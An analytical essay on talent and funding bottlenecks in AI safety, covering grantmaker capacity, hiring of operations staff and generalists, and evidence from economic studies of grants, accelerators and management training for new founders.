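The claim that grantmakers are scarce deserves some scepticism because Coefficient Giving has made it mostly in job advertisements. A critic who sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The critic asked why a shortage of grantmakers should leave money unspent if such obvious recipients exist. The fund hires temporary evaluators who look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars.

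The head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team gave several possible answers. An organisation may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its extra work may be useful but fall below the funder's threshold. It may also have become able to spend more only recently, or be waiting for someone to review its request. The last of these is a shortage of grantmakers. But a funder chooses its threshold, and a high one will leave money unspent however many founders there are. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

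Coefficient Giving's staff have also disagreed about whom they need. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, suggested that candidates should be fairly senior, with perhaps six years' experience and a focus on AI safety. The head of the governance team replied that people straight from university often suited the general roles, and named four such hires, including Hazell. Another commenter pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. The funder can hire only as many juniors as its experienced staff have time to manage, so it too is short of managers.

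Some people have suggested recruiting experienced grantmakers from other fields, who already know how to judge a proposal and would only need to learn about AI safety. That would probably work better for assessing applications than for active grantmaking, which requires deciding what the field is missing. Oliver Habryka wants a similar skill in founders, an independent grasp of which problems matter. If few people have it, funders and new organisations are competing for them, and hiring someone to look for founders may mean losing a potential founder.

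Habryka's own remedy is to use evaluators' time more carefully. Lightcone Commons, which he launched in July 2026, lets several funders share a pool of evaluators, who receive 2 per cent of the money they direct. Mowshowitz expected its first round to distribute about $20 million. Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, or nine minutes on each of the 200 applications, though Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as long. On the new platform, evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know, and applicants have to answer only four questions. The scheme would help founders with a good idea but no reputation only if an evaluator takes the time to look at them.

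### Which organisations the new money can reach

More money may make existing organisations larger without creating new ones. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that this is about to happen in Washington, where only a handful of groups lobby for AI safety. When Anthropic wanted to fund political advocacy, it found few established groups led by credible political staff. Leicht expects newly rich AI company staff to have the same few groups to choose from. These donors can then give the groups more money than the groups can use well, or keep it.

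The problem reinforces itself, because the largest groups gain contacts and a track record that help them raise more. Leicht thinks these groups have also committed themselves to one political strategy. In mid-2026 a draft federal bill proposed stronger rules for frontier AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. One leading safety group opposed it and ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias, but whether or not the bill was good, a politician or donor who wanted that compromise had almost no organisation to turn to.

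Leicht is writing about political advocacy, where connections and reputation take years to build. Research should be easier to enter, because a group can start with a good question and some computing power. But the same pattern could appear there if donors give to the names they know. The large grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI suggest that organisations with a track record raise money easily.

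Some founders may find money scarce even when the total is huge. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports a prediction that donors from AI companies will avoid charities that threaten their industry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it to protect Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to check, since funders can also reject campaigns they think won't work. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* says that some partisan organisations can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and still need small donors.

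Leicht wants people to build a wider range of organisations before the new donors start giving. There isn't much time, because many Anthropic employees will be able to give away most of their shares starting next spring. A pre-seed grant that a founder received from Project Tailwind this December would end between September 2027 and June 2028, when those donors may be looking for organisations to fund.

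## Finding managers and operations staff

Once founders have money, they have to hire. Three or four people can share the office work and supervise one another, but a larger team needs staff whose main job is to keep it running. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews, MATS found that this need appears at about ten staff. Smaller organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", researchers who run experiments quickly within an established line of work. Those with 10 to 30 staff also prioritised "Amplifiers", people who manage and communicate well.

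### What the posts involve

A head of operations makes sure staff get paid, contracts get signed and hiring rounds finish. A chief of staff takes on work that one leader would otherwise do. Matt Handzel, for example, spent the summer of 2026 as chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), Handzel worked mostly on recruitment, writing job descriptions and approaching candidates. A research manager, as MATS uses the term, guides and coordinates researchers so that they can concentrate on their projects. A programme manager runs a programme such as a fellowship or a series of workshops.

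One vacancy can stop an organisation from growing. Suppose an institute has three senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors well. It can take on only 12 juniors, even if a funder offers to pay for 20. Hiring a research manager to handle the routine supervision of four more would raise the limit to 16. If a senior researcher resigned before the manager was hired, the limit would fall to eight.

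Not having a head of operations slows growth less directly. The director has to run hiring rounds and deal with contracts, which leaves less time for supervision and fundraising. New staff arrive late and then wait longer for decisions. MATS's advertisement for a *Recruiting Lead* describes a plan to double its size by filling more than 40 full-time posts in a year, so a delay in filling that job could hold up all the other hires.

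### Hundreds of applicants, few of them qualified

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026), written for Kairos and Constellation, Topaz, agucova and Bates report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy outside research often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. By "qualified" they mean strongly committed to the mission, familiar with AI safety and generally competent.

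The non-research vacancies in these figures were mainly at field-building, research and policy non-profits, and required more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides, which excludes most accountants and lawyers. Topaz and colleagues don't name the employers or say how many hiring rounds they counted. They had run training programmes for two years and talked to about 30 senior leaders in six months, so they were well placed to notice a pattern. But the figures, like their counts of training programmes, come from an announcement of their own residency for generalists.

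Requiring three things also shrinks the pool of candidates quickly. If 300 people apply, a fifth of them meet each requirement, and the requirements are independent, only two or three people will meet all three. Dropping the requirement to know the field would leave 12. Whether employers face a shortage therefore depends heavily on whether new employees could learn about AI safety on the job.

Topaz and colleagues think that how much operations staff need to know about AI safety depends on the work. They call finance, law and human resources "hard" operations, which an experienced professional from outside the field can usually do without knowing much about AI safety. "Soft" operations, which include managing programmes and developing staff, need someone who understands the field well enough to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. For example, the person choosing mentors for a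 research fellowship needs an opinion on interpretability, while the accountant running its payroll does not.

The distinction helps to explain why Marius Hobbhahn found operations staff more easily than he had feared. Apollo Research's people and operations manager, Joping Chai, came from outside AI safety, having worked at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. Small organisations can't separate the two kinds of work so clearly. When Kairos advertised for a head of operations or generalist as its third employee, it wanted one person to both build and run the organisation.

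Many applicants find it hard to accept that the field complains of a shortage of people yet rejects so many. In May 2026 BlueDot held an online panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, on which Chai spoke. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026), by a student organiser at UCLA, describes frustration in the audience, which included many mid-career professionals and people whom the new residency had just rejected. They asked how a field so short of people could be so selective. The panellists explained how to stand out from other applicants, which, as the organiser noticed, didn't answer the question.

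### What employers said in interviews

John Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025 covered 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. They told him that the field has too few senior people who can supervise others. An organisation that can't spare anyone to train a junior will hire only people who need little supervision, and a bad hire takes up time it doesn't have. It can therefore have money and vacancies and still reject nearly all of its hundreds of keen applicants.

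Teichman found that these employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to praise from a colleague known for accurate judgement, than to credentials, interviews or publications. One interviewee dismissed academic references because every professor calls their students brilliant. Some employers wanted fellowships longer than three months, to see who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, so they could assess four or five times as many people.

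Teichman presents his findings as impressions, without counts. MATS chose the organisations and trains the kind of people they hire, so it gains if they say that training matters. Still, the finding that supervisors are scarce is not especially flattering to MATS, which trains many of the juniors employers lack time to supervise. Some of the larger organisations gave a different reason for not growing, saying they had room for more staff but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

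A smaller study in spring 2026 looked directly at operations and management jobs. Two generalists who were trying to enter the field approached about 20 organisations and published their findings after seven interviews and one written reply. Two of the interviews were with the same person, so the eight accounts seem to come from seven people, most of whom worked in field-building or governance. The pair acknowledged that their own difficulty finding work made them likely to see a gap, and that they had started with a new fellowship in mind as the solution.

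Nearly all the interviewees filled management and operations posts mainly through personal connections. Open advertisements produced few suitable candidates, partly because AI has made applications so easy to write that a good one no longer shows clear thinking or real interest. Managers who have worked only in AI safety also find it hard to judge experience in government or consulting. Recommendations avoid these problems, but they help only candidates who already know someone able to recommend them.

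Employers who hire this way can't tell whether qualified strangers exist. One reader of the study, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised that experienced people were scarce. The bootcamp attracts fairly large numbers of accomplished professionals who want to work on problems such as AI safety, and many of them are generalists. The reader asked for introductions to the employers. These professionals may not be good enough, but the exchange is a small example of the unreachable skills that Santos and Hani describe.

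Interviewees disagreed about how much a newcomer needs to know. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks for most of these jobs. One organisation hired such a person, who had no background in the field, to deal with outside institutions, and credited them with a very large improvement in its efficiency. The interviewee who had hired the most people said experience in other non-profits was the best sign of a good operations candidate. One interviewee thought even a strong project manager would struggle as a research manager without a research background, while another thought seniority mattered more.

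Someone who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted the estimate of a few weeks. People in the field have very different views of the problem, and a newcomer may learn a summary of each without understanding any of them. An accountant can do excellent work knowing only the summaries, but the employer would have to limit how far they could be promoted, or risk giving strategic decisions to someone who can't judge them. Other organisations might also hire the accountant for a job that needs this judgement. The objection is much stronger for future directors than for someone who will spend five years running payroll.

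Relying on insiders also has drawbacks. One interviewee described operations staff who had no operations experience and worked like researchers, so colleagues had to correct their work and arrange more training. Another had watched researchers become managers out of duty and learn the job from courses and AI tools. A third worked at a six-year-old organisation that had kept no record of how it made decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. A new head of operations there would spend months relearning what earlier staff knew, and their successor might have to do the same.

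The study's clearest counterexample was a small, established research organisation that had recently filled its operations vacancy through a referral and didn't consider hiring one of its main problems. The shortage probably affects new organisations and those with few contacts most, which fits a lack of support better than a general lack of able people.

### What leaders say the field needs

Surveys cover more people than these interviews, but their questions are less precise. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism rated skills from 1 to 7 by how valuable they would be "to recruit for across the EA movement" over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8, and management and knowledge of government also scored highly. Philosophical training scored 3.0.

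The question covered the whole movement, including global health and animal welfare. The respondents thought only about 27 per cent of its resources should go to AI. The organisers chose whom to invite with decisions about branding and funding in mind, and gave them 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire. The rating also measures value rather than scarcity, so a high rating doesn't show that there is a shortage.

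Another part of the survey comes closer to measuring the shadow price. Rethink Priorities asked how much money would compensate an organisation for leaving a post empty. The average answer was about $270,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. The estimated loss from hiring the second-best candidate for a senior post instead of the best was about $455,000. By these estimates, hiring the second-best candidate is worth almost $1 million more than leaving the senior post empty.

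If AI safety organisations value senior staff this highly, it seems strange that they leave senior posts open while they wait for an ideal candidate, and that they don't pay far more. Kairos, for example, offers the heads of its programmes $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the dollar values that survey respondents put on senior staff are shaky. Some respondents found the questions too difficult, a few very large answers can raise an average a lot, and most organisations in the sample were not AI safety groups.

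The more recent survey concerns AI more directly. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. In their summary of the event, the organisers reported that attendees broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. They drew that conclusion from memos that attendees wrote and circulated. The survey asked about the probability of catastrophe, when advanced AI would arrive and where to direct resources, so it does not show how many of the 59 agreed about talent.

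In the closest survey question, attendees could choose up to three areas of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15 per cent. This may show that attendees wanted more people who can deal with institutions, but the question didn't mention managers or founders. One attendee wrote that recruiting experienced people who could start and lead competent organisations was much more important than recruiting more juniors.

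The results also depend on who was invited. A critic estimated that the invited group represents perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and objected that the organisers had recommended influential memos before polling people. An organiser replied that attendees soon chose by vote which memos were displayed prominently, and that many people had formed their views earlier. Even a perfect sample of leaders would leave out the generalists whom employers reject. Leaders know how often a hiring search fails, but they can't easily know who would have succeeded with some help.

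### A missing career ladder or missing years

Topaz and colleagues argue that the field caused its own shortage of leaders. A would-be researcher can take a BlueDot course, then a technical bootcamp and a part-time research programme, and then join MATS and apply for a junior post. A would-be generalist usually runs a university group and hopes that a field-building organisation will hire them. Employers won't trust an untested person with a critical job, and there are few places where generalists can prove themselves. Judging by the programme counts in an earlier section, most newcomers see research as the way in.

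A few years ago, someone could more easily prove their ability by starting a project that nobody else was running. The field now has more institutions and more need for coordination, which deters newcomers without a reputation. Topaz and colleagues aren't sure that this does more harm than good in most cases, but fewer people now get the experience that employers want.

One of the two generalists behind the interview study had set up finance, sales and other departments for architecture firms and IT consultancies, and began moving full-time into AI safety in July 2025. Four job boards listed 25 suitable posts over about five weeks in late summer and autumn. The generalist also found six programmes for people outside research, applied to four and got into one, and thought that already having a concrete project helped. People in the field say they want this kind of career, and the experience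 led to a self-funded investigation of why such careers are difficult.

The main reply is that experience takes years, so a one-summer programme cannot supply it. Several people in the interview study said that motivated juniors were already plentiful, and that the scarce people were those who had managed staff or dealt with governments long enough to develop judgement. Resolution's search for an experienced operations chief is an example of this scarcity.

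Topaz and colleagues answer that motivated juniors learn fairly quickly and would be useful even if transformative AI were less than three years away. Kairos (2026), announcing a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, says it once expected its best participants to take one to three years to have an effect. It now expects five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and leave university or well-paid jobs sooner. The estimate covers only the most promising participants, such as the top tenth of its research programme, and measures how soon they start useful work, which is a much lower standard than readiness to lead an organisation.

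Both arguments can be right because they concern different jobs. A capable graduate may be able to organise a conference after three months of practice, but that is too little time to learn how to dismiss a colleague fairly or run an organisation of 100 people. A career ladder that starts now would supply some programme managers next year and some directors several years later.

AI may also be reducing the number of junior jobs in which people gain experience. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers got much more from AI coding tools, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work and more for judgement within two to five years. If each senior person can do more alone, employers have less reason to train juniors, and in a few years fewer people will have the experience employers want.

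A faster route is to bring in people who gained their experience elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) opened a residency in November for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to work on AI safety. It lasts six weeks to six months, requires no background in machine learning and pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Few charities could match that pay. The residency is also for research leaders, and there is no equivalent for, say, an operations director at a large hospital.

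Existing managers could also improve. Joe Hajj, one of the new residency's first participants, interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and found that people usually start managing without training, then learn by trial and error or look for help on their own. Hajj used the findings to develop a series of workshops, which were still being piloted in August. Training people who already manage researchers is cheap and doesn't require finding new people, so it may bring quick gains.

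### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation designed the Generator Residency as an entry point for generalists. It ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. The organisers planned for 15 to 30 people and took 27. Residents spent the first few weeks writing project proposals and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project alone or in a group. Some could stay for three more months.

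Handzel and other residents did much of the work that employers say they can't find people for. Eliana Du was chief of staff to the head of Constellation's events and visitors team, and helped with a search for a chief executive. Andrew Wei worked on recruitment at METR. Sean Ahrens looked for possible founders at events for investors and entrepreneurs, and advised MATS on its new founders' track. Du and Ahrens were therefore learning to support leaders while helping to find them.

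Two projects tried to make it easier to find experienced people. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for mid-career professionals in areas such as law, finance and cybersecurity. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information, with consent, about people who applied to them or took part in their programmes. It gives employers a way to find people besides asking friends. Searches of it could show whether experienced people are scarce or just hard to reach, depending on whether employers soon find good candidates nobody knew about or all find the same few names.

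The organisers aim to place most of the residents who want jobs in full-time posts within 12 months, by August 2027. Kairos calls the first cohort successful and is hiring someone to run a more ambitious version, but has published no placement figures. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), two programmes that grew out of the residency were still operating in the autumn. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into American policy work. Both bring experienced people into new roles, although the residency was a summer scheme for early-career generalists.

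Several residents were probably strong candidates before the residency. At least one was a co-president of Stanford's AI safety group, and the organisers turned away enough applicants to fill a good part of the audience at BlueDot's panel. A high placement rate next August would be hard to interpret for the same reason as the incubators' totals.

Other organisations have responded to the same diagnosis. Gen Stream started a programme in London for early-career generalists, pointing out that the Generator Residency runs only once a year, and only in the United States. Gen Stream warned applicants that a cohort might not go ahead without enough interest or suitable applicants. One reader of the UCLA organiser's essay worried that the easiest paid work may become training other newcomers, that the trainers would have little contact with leading researchers, and that the training would become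 less useful as it spread.

Kairos itself had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced its grant, and it wants 18 by the end of the year. It was advertising ten posts, including heads of its residency, incubator and database work. A commenter warned that it was attempting too many new things at once and might have to dismiss people later. If its programmes work, they will add to the supply of generalists, but until then Kairos will compete for experienced managers with the organisations it wants to help.

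## Controlled studies of founder support in other fields

Economists studying business grants, start-up programmes and management training have compared founders who got help with similar people who didn't. AI safety incubators lack such a comparison. The economists' results show when support creates founders, when it speeds up people who would have founded something anyway, and when it has little effect.

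### Grants that created founders

The best evidence that support can create founders comes from Nigeria. In 2011 the government launched YouWiN!, a business plan competition for people aged 40 or under, and almost 24,000 people applied. Markers chose 6,000 applicants for a four-day course and later picked 2,400 semi-finalists. The best plans won outright, and a lottery among 1,841 of the other semi-finalists chose 729 more winners. Each winner got about $50,000 in four instalments. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, followed the lottery's winners and losers for several years.

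Chance decided who won the lottery, so the two groups were alike on average beforehand. Selection, which makes incubators' totals so hard to interpret, therefore can't explain later differences between the groups.

Among applicants who wanted to start a new firm, 54 per cent of losers and about 91 per cent of winners were running a business three years later. So about 37 of every 100 winners had a business because of the grant. Many of these extra firms had more than one worker, since the grant also raised the share with at least ten workers from 11 per cent to about 34 per cent.

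Winners were only 12 percentage points more likely than losers to be working at all, which suggests that about two-thirds of the extra founders would otherwise have had another job. In that respect they resemble researchers who would stay in a salaried job without a grant.

McKenzie also worked out why the grants had such a large effect. A founder who can borrow freely expands until one more unit of capital earns only what it costs to borrow:

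f_K = r

If f_K is the extra output from one more unit of capital and r is the interest rate, a founder who can borrow freely expands until f_K equals r. A grant makes this founder richer but gives them no reason to expand further. A founder who can't borrow has to stop while f_K is still above r, and the gap measures the net gain from one more unit of capital. Founders who won grants bought equipment and hired staff, and their businesses were still larger than the losers' after the payments ended, so they had been short of money. They had no more mentors, business contacts or confidence than the losers.

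Losers had taken the same four-day course as winners, and winners received hardly any extra mentoring, so the study doesn't show that advice is useless. Its main weakness as a guide to AI safety is the setting, where fewer than 3 per cent of the losing would-be founders got a formal loan in any year, and fewer than 3 per cent got outside investment. The gains were also smaller in 2016, during an economic crisis, but had not disappeared.

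### Training without money

Project GATE, a programme backed by the US Department of Labor, offered free classes and individual advice on starting a business. It randomly assigned more than 4,000 applicants in Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Maine to free training or a control group. Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman analysed the results in *Behind the GATE Experiment* (2015).

People who were unemployed when they applied were more likely to own a business soon afterwards if they had been offered training, but the difference faded, so at best the training led some people to try sooner. The researchers found no effect on sales, earnings or the number of employees over five years. They also found no strong or lasting gains among the people one would expect to benefit most, such as those with little access to credit.

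The control group could look for training elsewhere, so the study measures the effect of offering free training, not of training compared with none. Most applicants also wanted to start ordinary small businesses. Even so, a sample this large would probably have revealed a big effect. McKenzie cites a similar result from a small competition in Ghana, where winners got individual training but no cash and their firms grew no faster. Short courses for people who want to found AI safety organisations could also have little effect if nobody pays the participants to use what they learn.

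### Money without advice

In Chile, money alone also had little effect. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, brings founders from around the world to the country for six months. It gives them about $40,000, without taking a share of the company, and space in a shared office. Judges score the applications, and roughly the top 100 in each round get in.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) compares start-ups ranked just above and just below the cut-off for admission, which were probably much alike. Of the 3,258 applicants on record, 616 took part, and they were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the others to raise money afterwards. Near the cut-off, however, cash and office space had no detectable effect on money raised, staff or survival. The 5.6-point difference probably reflects the judges' skill in choosing start-ups,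 and the same may be true of AI safety incubators' totals.

This is fairly weak evidence that cash and offices do nothing, though. Some successful applicants turned down their places and officials favoured certain kinds of start-up, so ranking above the line raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. Comparing start-ups just above and just below the line would therefore show only about a sixth of any benefit from taking part. The estimates also varied a lot with the method, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

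Start-Up Chile also ran a smaller programme, the "entrepreneurship school". Two months after arriving, founders could pitch for a place. Judges accepted 59 of the 276 who competed, usually those who scored at least 3.6. Those accepted met staff, other founders and an industry expert for half an hour a month, set goals and had to account for their progress. The programme also introduced them to prominent visitors and publicised their companies.

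Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compare founders who scored just above 3.6 with those just below it. They estimate that the school increased the chance of getting further funding by 21 percentage points and the average amount of funding from $37,000 to $112,000. It doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8, but had no effect on survival.

These estimates are fragile because there were only 59 places. Two of the six main results were significant only at the 10 per cent level, and lost even that significance when a single company was removed. Investors may also have responded to the publicity rather than to anything the founders learned. Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board during the research. If the results are right, regular advice on top of money strengthened companies that already existed. They don't show whether such support creates founders, because all the applicants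 had already started or planned a company.

Grants of similar size had large effects on firms in Nigeria but no visible effect in Chile, probably because Start-Up Chile's applicants had other ways to raise money. About a quarter had already raised some before applying. In AI safety, an unknown researcher with no savings is more like the Nigerian applicants, and a well-known one whom funders are pursuing is more like the Chilean ones. Small early grants are therefore more likely to create founders among people funders haven't heard of, but grantmakers have the least time to look for them.

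### Accelerators and the founders they choose

Accelerators give groups of start-ups a few months of intensive mentoring, usually in return for a small share of each company. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) uses confidential records from three leading American accelerators, covering four cohorts from 2011 and 2012. More than 3,100 start-ups applied, and the study compares the 45 that got in with 217 that reached the late rounds of selection and just missed out. One director recalled a seven-and-a-half-hour meeting to choose between them.

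Over the next two to three years, two cohorts raised 47 per cent more than their near misses, and another raised 171 per cent more. These three cohorts also reached funding milestones sooner. The fourth raised no more than its near misses, and its websites got a third less traffic. In all four cohorts, companies were 21 to 35 percentage points more likely than the near misses to have survived or been acquired.

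The accelerator's next cohort did well, and the directors thought the programme had improved since the unsuccessful one. Most AI safety incubators have run only one or two cohorts, so a poor first result shouldn't be decisive.

Hallen and colleagues couldn't compare start-ups at an exact cut-off, because the accelerators didn't rank them. The accepted group was also stronger in some respects. Having already raised venture capital increased a finalist's chance of taking part from about 14 to 69 per cent. The researchers adjusted for differences like this but couldn't adjust for qualities only the interviewers saw, so some of the measured benefit may still come from selection.

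The researchers also found that taking part increased funding more for teams that included a previous founder than for other teams. This suggests that accelerators don't work mainly by impressing investors, since that should help unproven founders most. Founders also became more likely to leave their other jobs and work on the company full-time, but this didn't explain the gains. From more than 70 interviews, the researchers concluded that founders benefited from consulting many mentors, customers and other founders in quick succession.

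AI safety incubators would find this kind of help hard to copy because it needs many experienced people with time to spare. An incubator that relied on the field's few senior people would have to take mentors away from existing organisations to help founders.

Other research also finds that capable founders get more from support. Assenova and Chang studied 6,723 start-ups in 281 accelerators across 147 countries. According to Strategic Management Explorer, in the year after an accelerator, revenue grew four times as much at start-ups whose founders had extensive knowledge and experience as at the others, and employment grew 12 times as much. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Some Founders in Startup Accelerators Do Better Than Others*, Assenova and Chang say that accelerators can help capable teams achieve more without improving results for the rest. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, however, suspect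 that the Chilean school did more for borderline founders than for the best ones, but they infer this from the gap between two estimates and didn't test it directly.

If Assenova and Chang are right, great founders may be the ones who use help best, so the common objection that they manage without it misses the point. The shortages of founders and support in AI safety would also make each other worse, because good support would achieve little without able founders, who would themselves achieve less without it.

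Accelerators can also do harm. In *Beyond Demo Day*, Baek and Hegde (2026) studied about 750,000 American start-ups and 329 accelerators. Better start-ups were more likely to join accelerators, and to join the better ones. To allow for this, the researchers used a method from education research that measures how much a teacher adds to pupils' results, given how strong the pupils were at the start. They found that most accelerators left companies worse off than joining none, while a small group produced large gains. According to NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value*, 60 to 80 per cent of accelerators are harmful, and they can distract founders and push them towards short-term goals.

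The ranking depends on how well the method separates an accelerator's effect on companies from its skill in choosing them. Hegde also founded Endless Frontier Labs, one of the accelerators that NYU Stern names among the best. Y Combinator, Kidd's example, is in the same group, so it seems to help companies as well as select good ones, but its record is a poor guide to how an average new incubator will do. AI safety now has several new incubators, so the variation between programmes matters more to its funders than the average.

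Baek and Hegde found that the best accelerators also closed weak companies sooner. *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* similarly reports that accelerator companies close earlier and more often than others, and raise less money before closing. This seems to conflict with the higher survival rates that Hallen and colleagues found, though the samples differ. A count of surviving organisations can mislead, because an incubator that persuades a founder to stop after six months may have saved that person a year and the funder a grant.

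Accelerators might also change what founders do later. *Do Accelerators Influence Entrepreneurs' Future Careers?*, by Yu, Cohen and Hallen, compares what accepted and almost accepted founders did after their start-ups. Some accelerators made people more likely to found or join other companies and others made them less likely, even though earlier research had found that these accelerators helped the start-ups. Funders therefore can't assume that an incubator will make people more committed to founding if their first AI safety organisation fails.

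### Teaching management to people who already run something

Founders also have to become managers, and *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues, 2013) tested whether outsiders can teach management, using 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month assessing every plant in the experiment. They then spent four more months in 14 of the plants, helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. The other six plants got only the assessment.

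Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year in the plants that got the full help, and their owners had opened more plants within three years. Many owners hadn't known about the practices or hadn't believed they would pay. The results suggest that ordinary management can be taught to people who are already in charge, which counts against the strictest version of the leadership-shortage view. They don't show that teaching creates founders, since the owners already had firms.

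Seventeen firms is a small sample, and international consultants are expensive. Textile plants also have well-established good practices that a consultant can teach. Payroll and hiring have them too, but deciding which research to stop does not. Training for AI safety managers, such as the workshops Joe Hajj piloted, would probably work best for tasks like payroll and hiring.

The team also found that a firm's size depended more on how many male relatives its owner could put in senior posts than on how well it was managed, because owners didn't trust outsiders. AI safety employers who hire through personal connections may be limiting their own growth in a similar way.

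When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but they were still better managed than the control plants. Managers had left and directors lacked time. The gains from training one person are therefore easily lost in an organisation that loses staff quickly.

### Scientists who become founders

None of these studies followed researchers as they became founders. The closest parallel is Activate, an American non-profit that pays for scientists and engineers to spend two years turning their research into an organisation. According to Activate's *A Proven Model, Built to Scale* (2025), it has supported 294 fellows and 235 companies since 2015, and they have raised over $5 billion. Activate reported these figures itself and has no comparison group.

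Activate gets more than 800 applications a year and accepts fewer than 6 per cent. Like the incubators' totals, its total of $5 billion, or about $21 million per company, can't show whether it turns people into founders or selects people who would have become founders anyway.

Activate's fellows get two years, compared with 12 weeks on MATS's founding track, and work with a mentor on technology, hiring, customers and finance. Activate says its companies have raised 50 times what donors gave, which implies about $100 million in donations, or roughly $340,000 per fellow. So Activate spends about as much on one person over two years as Hobbhahn wanted to spend on a team of five for six months.

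Alexis Harroun joined Activate alone, straight after her PhD, with an early idea for a rocket engine and no business experience. Activate encouraged her to interview potential customers, and within six months she had chosen a different first market. Her company, Juno Propulsion, now employs five people and will test its engine in orbit. Activate's support may have made her a founder, but she had already decided to start something when she applied.

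Tatta Bio, which builds AI tools for studying genomes, is a non-profit like most AI safety organisations. When one of its two founders got her own laboratory at MIT, she became chief scientist and her co-founder, an engineer, took over as chief executive. This arrangement might reassure a researcher who fears never getting back into research.

Activate also gives rejected applicants individual feedback, and more than a quarter of its 2025 applications came from people who had applied before. Project Tailwind won't answer every submission, so the founders it rejects have less to learn from. Activate has recently added a short programme for university scientists who are curious about founding a company but not ready for the fellowship. These scientists are probably the people most likely to need support to become founders, and accelerators usually don't see them.

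### How far the results apply to AI safety

Nearly all these studies measure success by money raised, staff or sales. AI safety charities rarely have sales, and the money they raise mostly reflects what a few funders think of them. If incubated founders raised more money, they might be doing better work, or the incubator might have taught them what one large funder likes. Some organisations can measure use instead. Tatta Bio, for example, reports that people at 530 institutions use its software. A group working on alignment theory has no comparable measure, and may take years to find out that its approach was wrong.

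One of the clearest benefits of good accelerators is that weak companies close sooner, because investors and customers turn them down. The lack of customers also weakens this benefit for charities. A weak charity can continue for as long as one funder renews its grant, and mentoring can't replace the missing refusals unless the mentors are willing to say that the work isn't useful.

AI safety also has too few new organisations for a comparison like McKenzie's, which had hundreds of winners and hundreds of losers. Even Hallen and colleagues' study, which had only 45 accepted start-ups, drew on four cohorts and more than 3,000 applicants, and its results differed between cohorts. A single good or bad organisation could reverse the result of a comparison in AI safety.

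Results also took time to appear. In Nigeria, the new firms' gain in staff was about four times as large after two years as after one. Funders who expect AI to transform the world within a few years may not want to wait that long for the benefits or the evidence.

None of these studies measures the harm that the commenter Cleo worried about. YouWiN! could exclude harmful businesses with a short list covering weapons, alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Nobody can write such a list for AI safety, where a sincere group might publish a dangerous method or discredit a good policy. A study that counted new organisations, as McKenzie's did, would record such a group as a success.

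## How programmes could test the two explanations

AI safety programmes already hold some of the evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations, because they keep records of everyone who applies. Publishing those records would take little work. Trials would show more, but they need more people than any one incubator admits.

### Records that programmes could publish now

The 2026 review of the field's hiring needs ends with a list of information that its author wanted to include and could not find.

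| Missing information | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Whether incubators struggle to find good founders, and what makes a founder promising | Incubators |
| Whether the field has enough leaders, and how people who aren't researchers come to lead charities | Boards and recruiters |
| How many people work full-time on AI safety in 2026, in every kind of job | A survey of employers |
| Whom policy and governance organisations need to hire | Those organisations |
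| Whom funders other than Coefficient Giving need to hire | Those funders |
| How hiring needs will change, for example as AI gets better at cybersecurity | Forecasters |

The headcount matters because whether a few dozen new founders a year is a lot depends on how many people could have founded something. The latest careful estimate the review's author had found dates from 2023.

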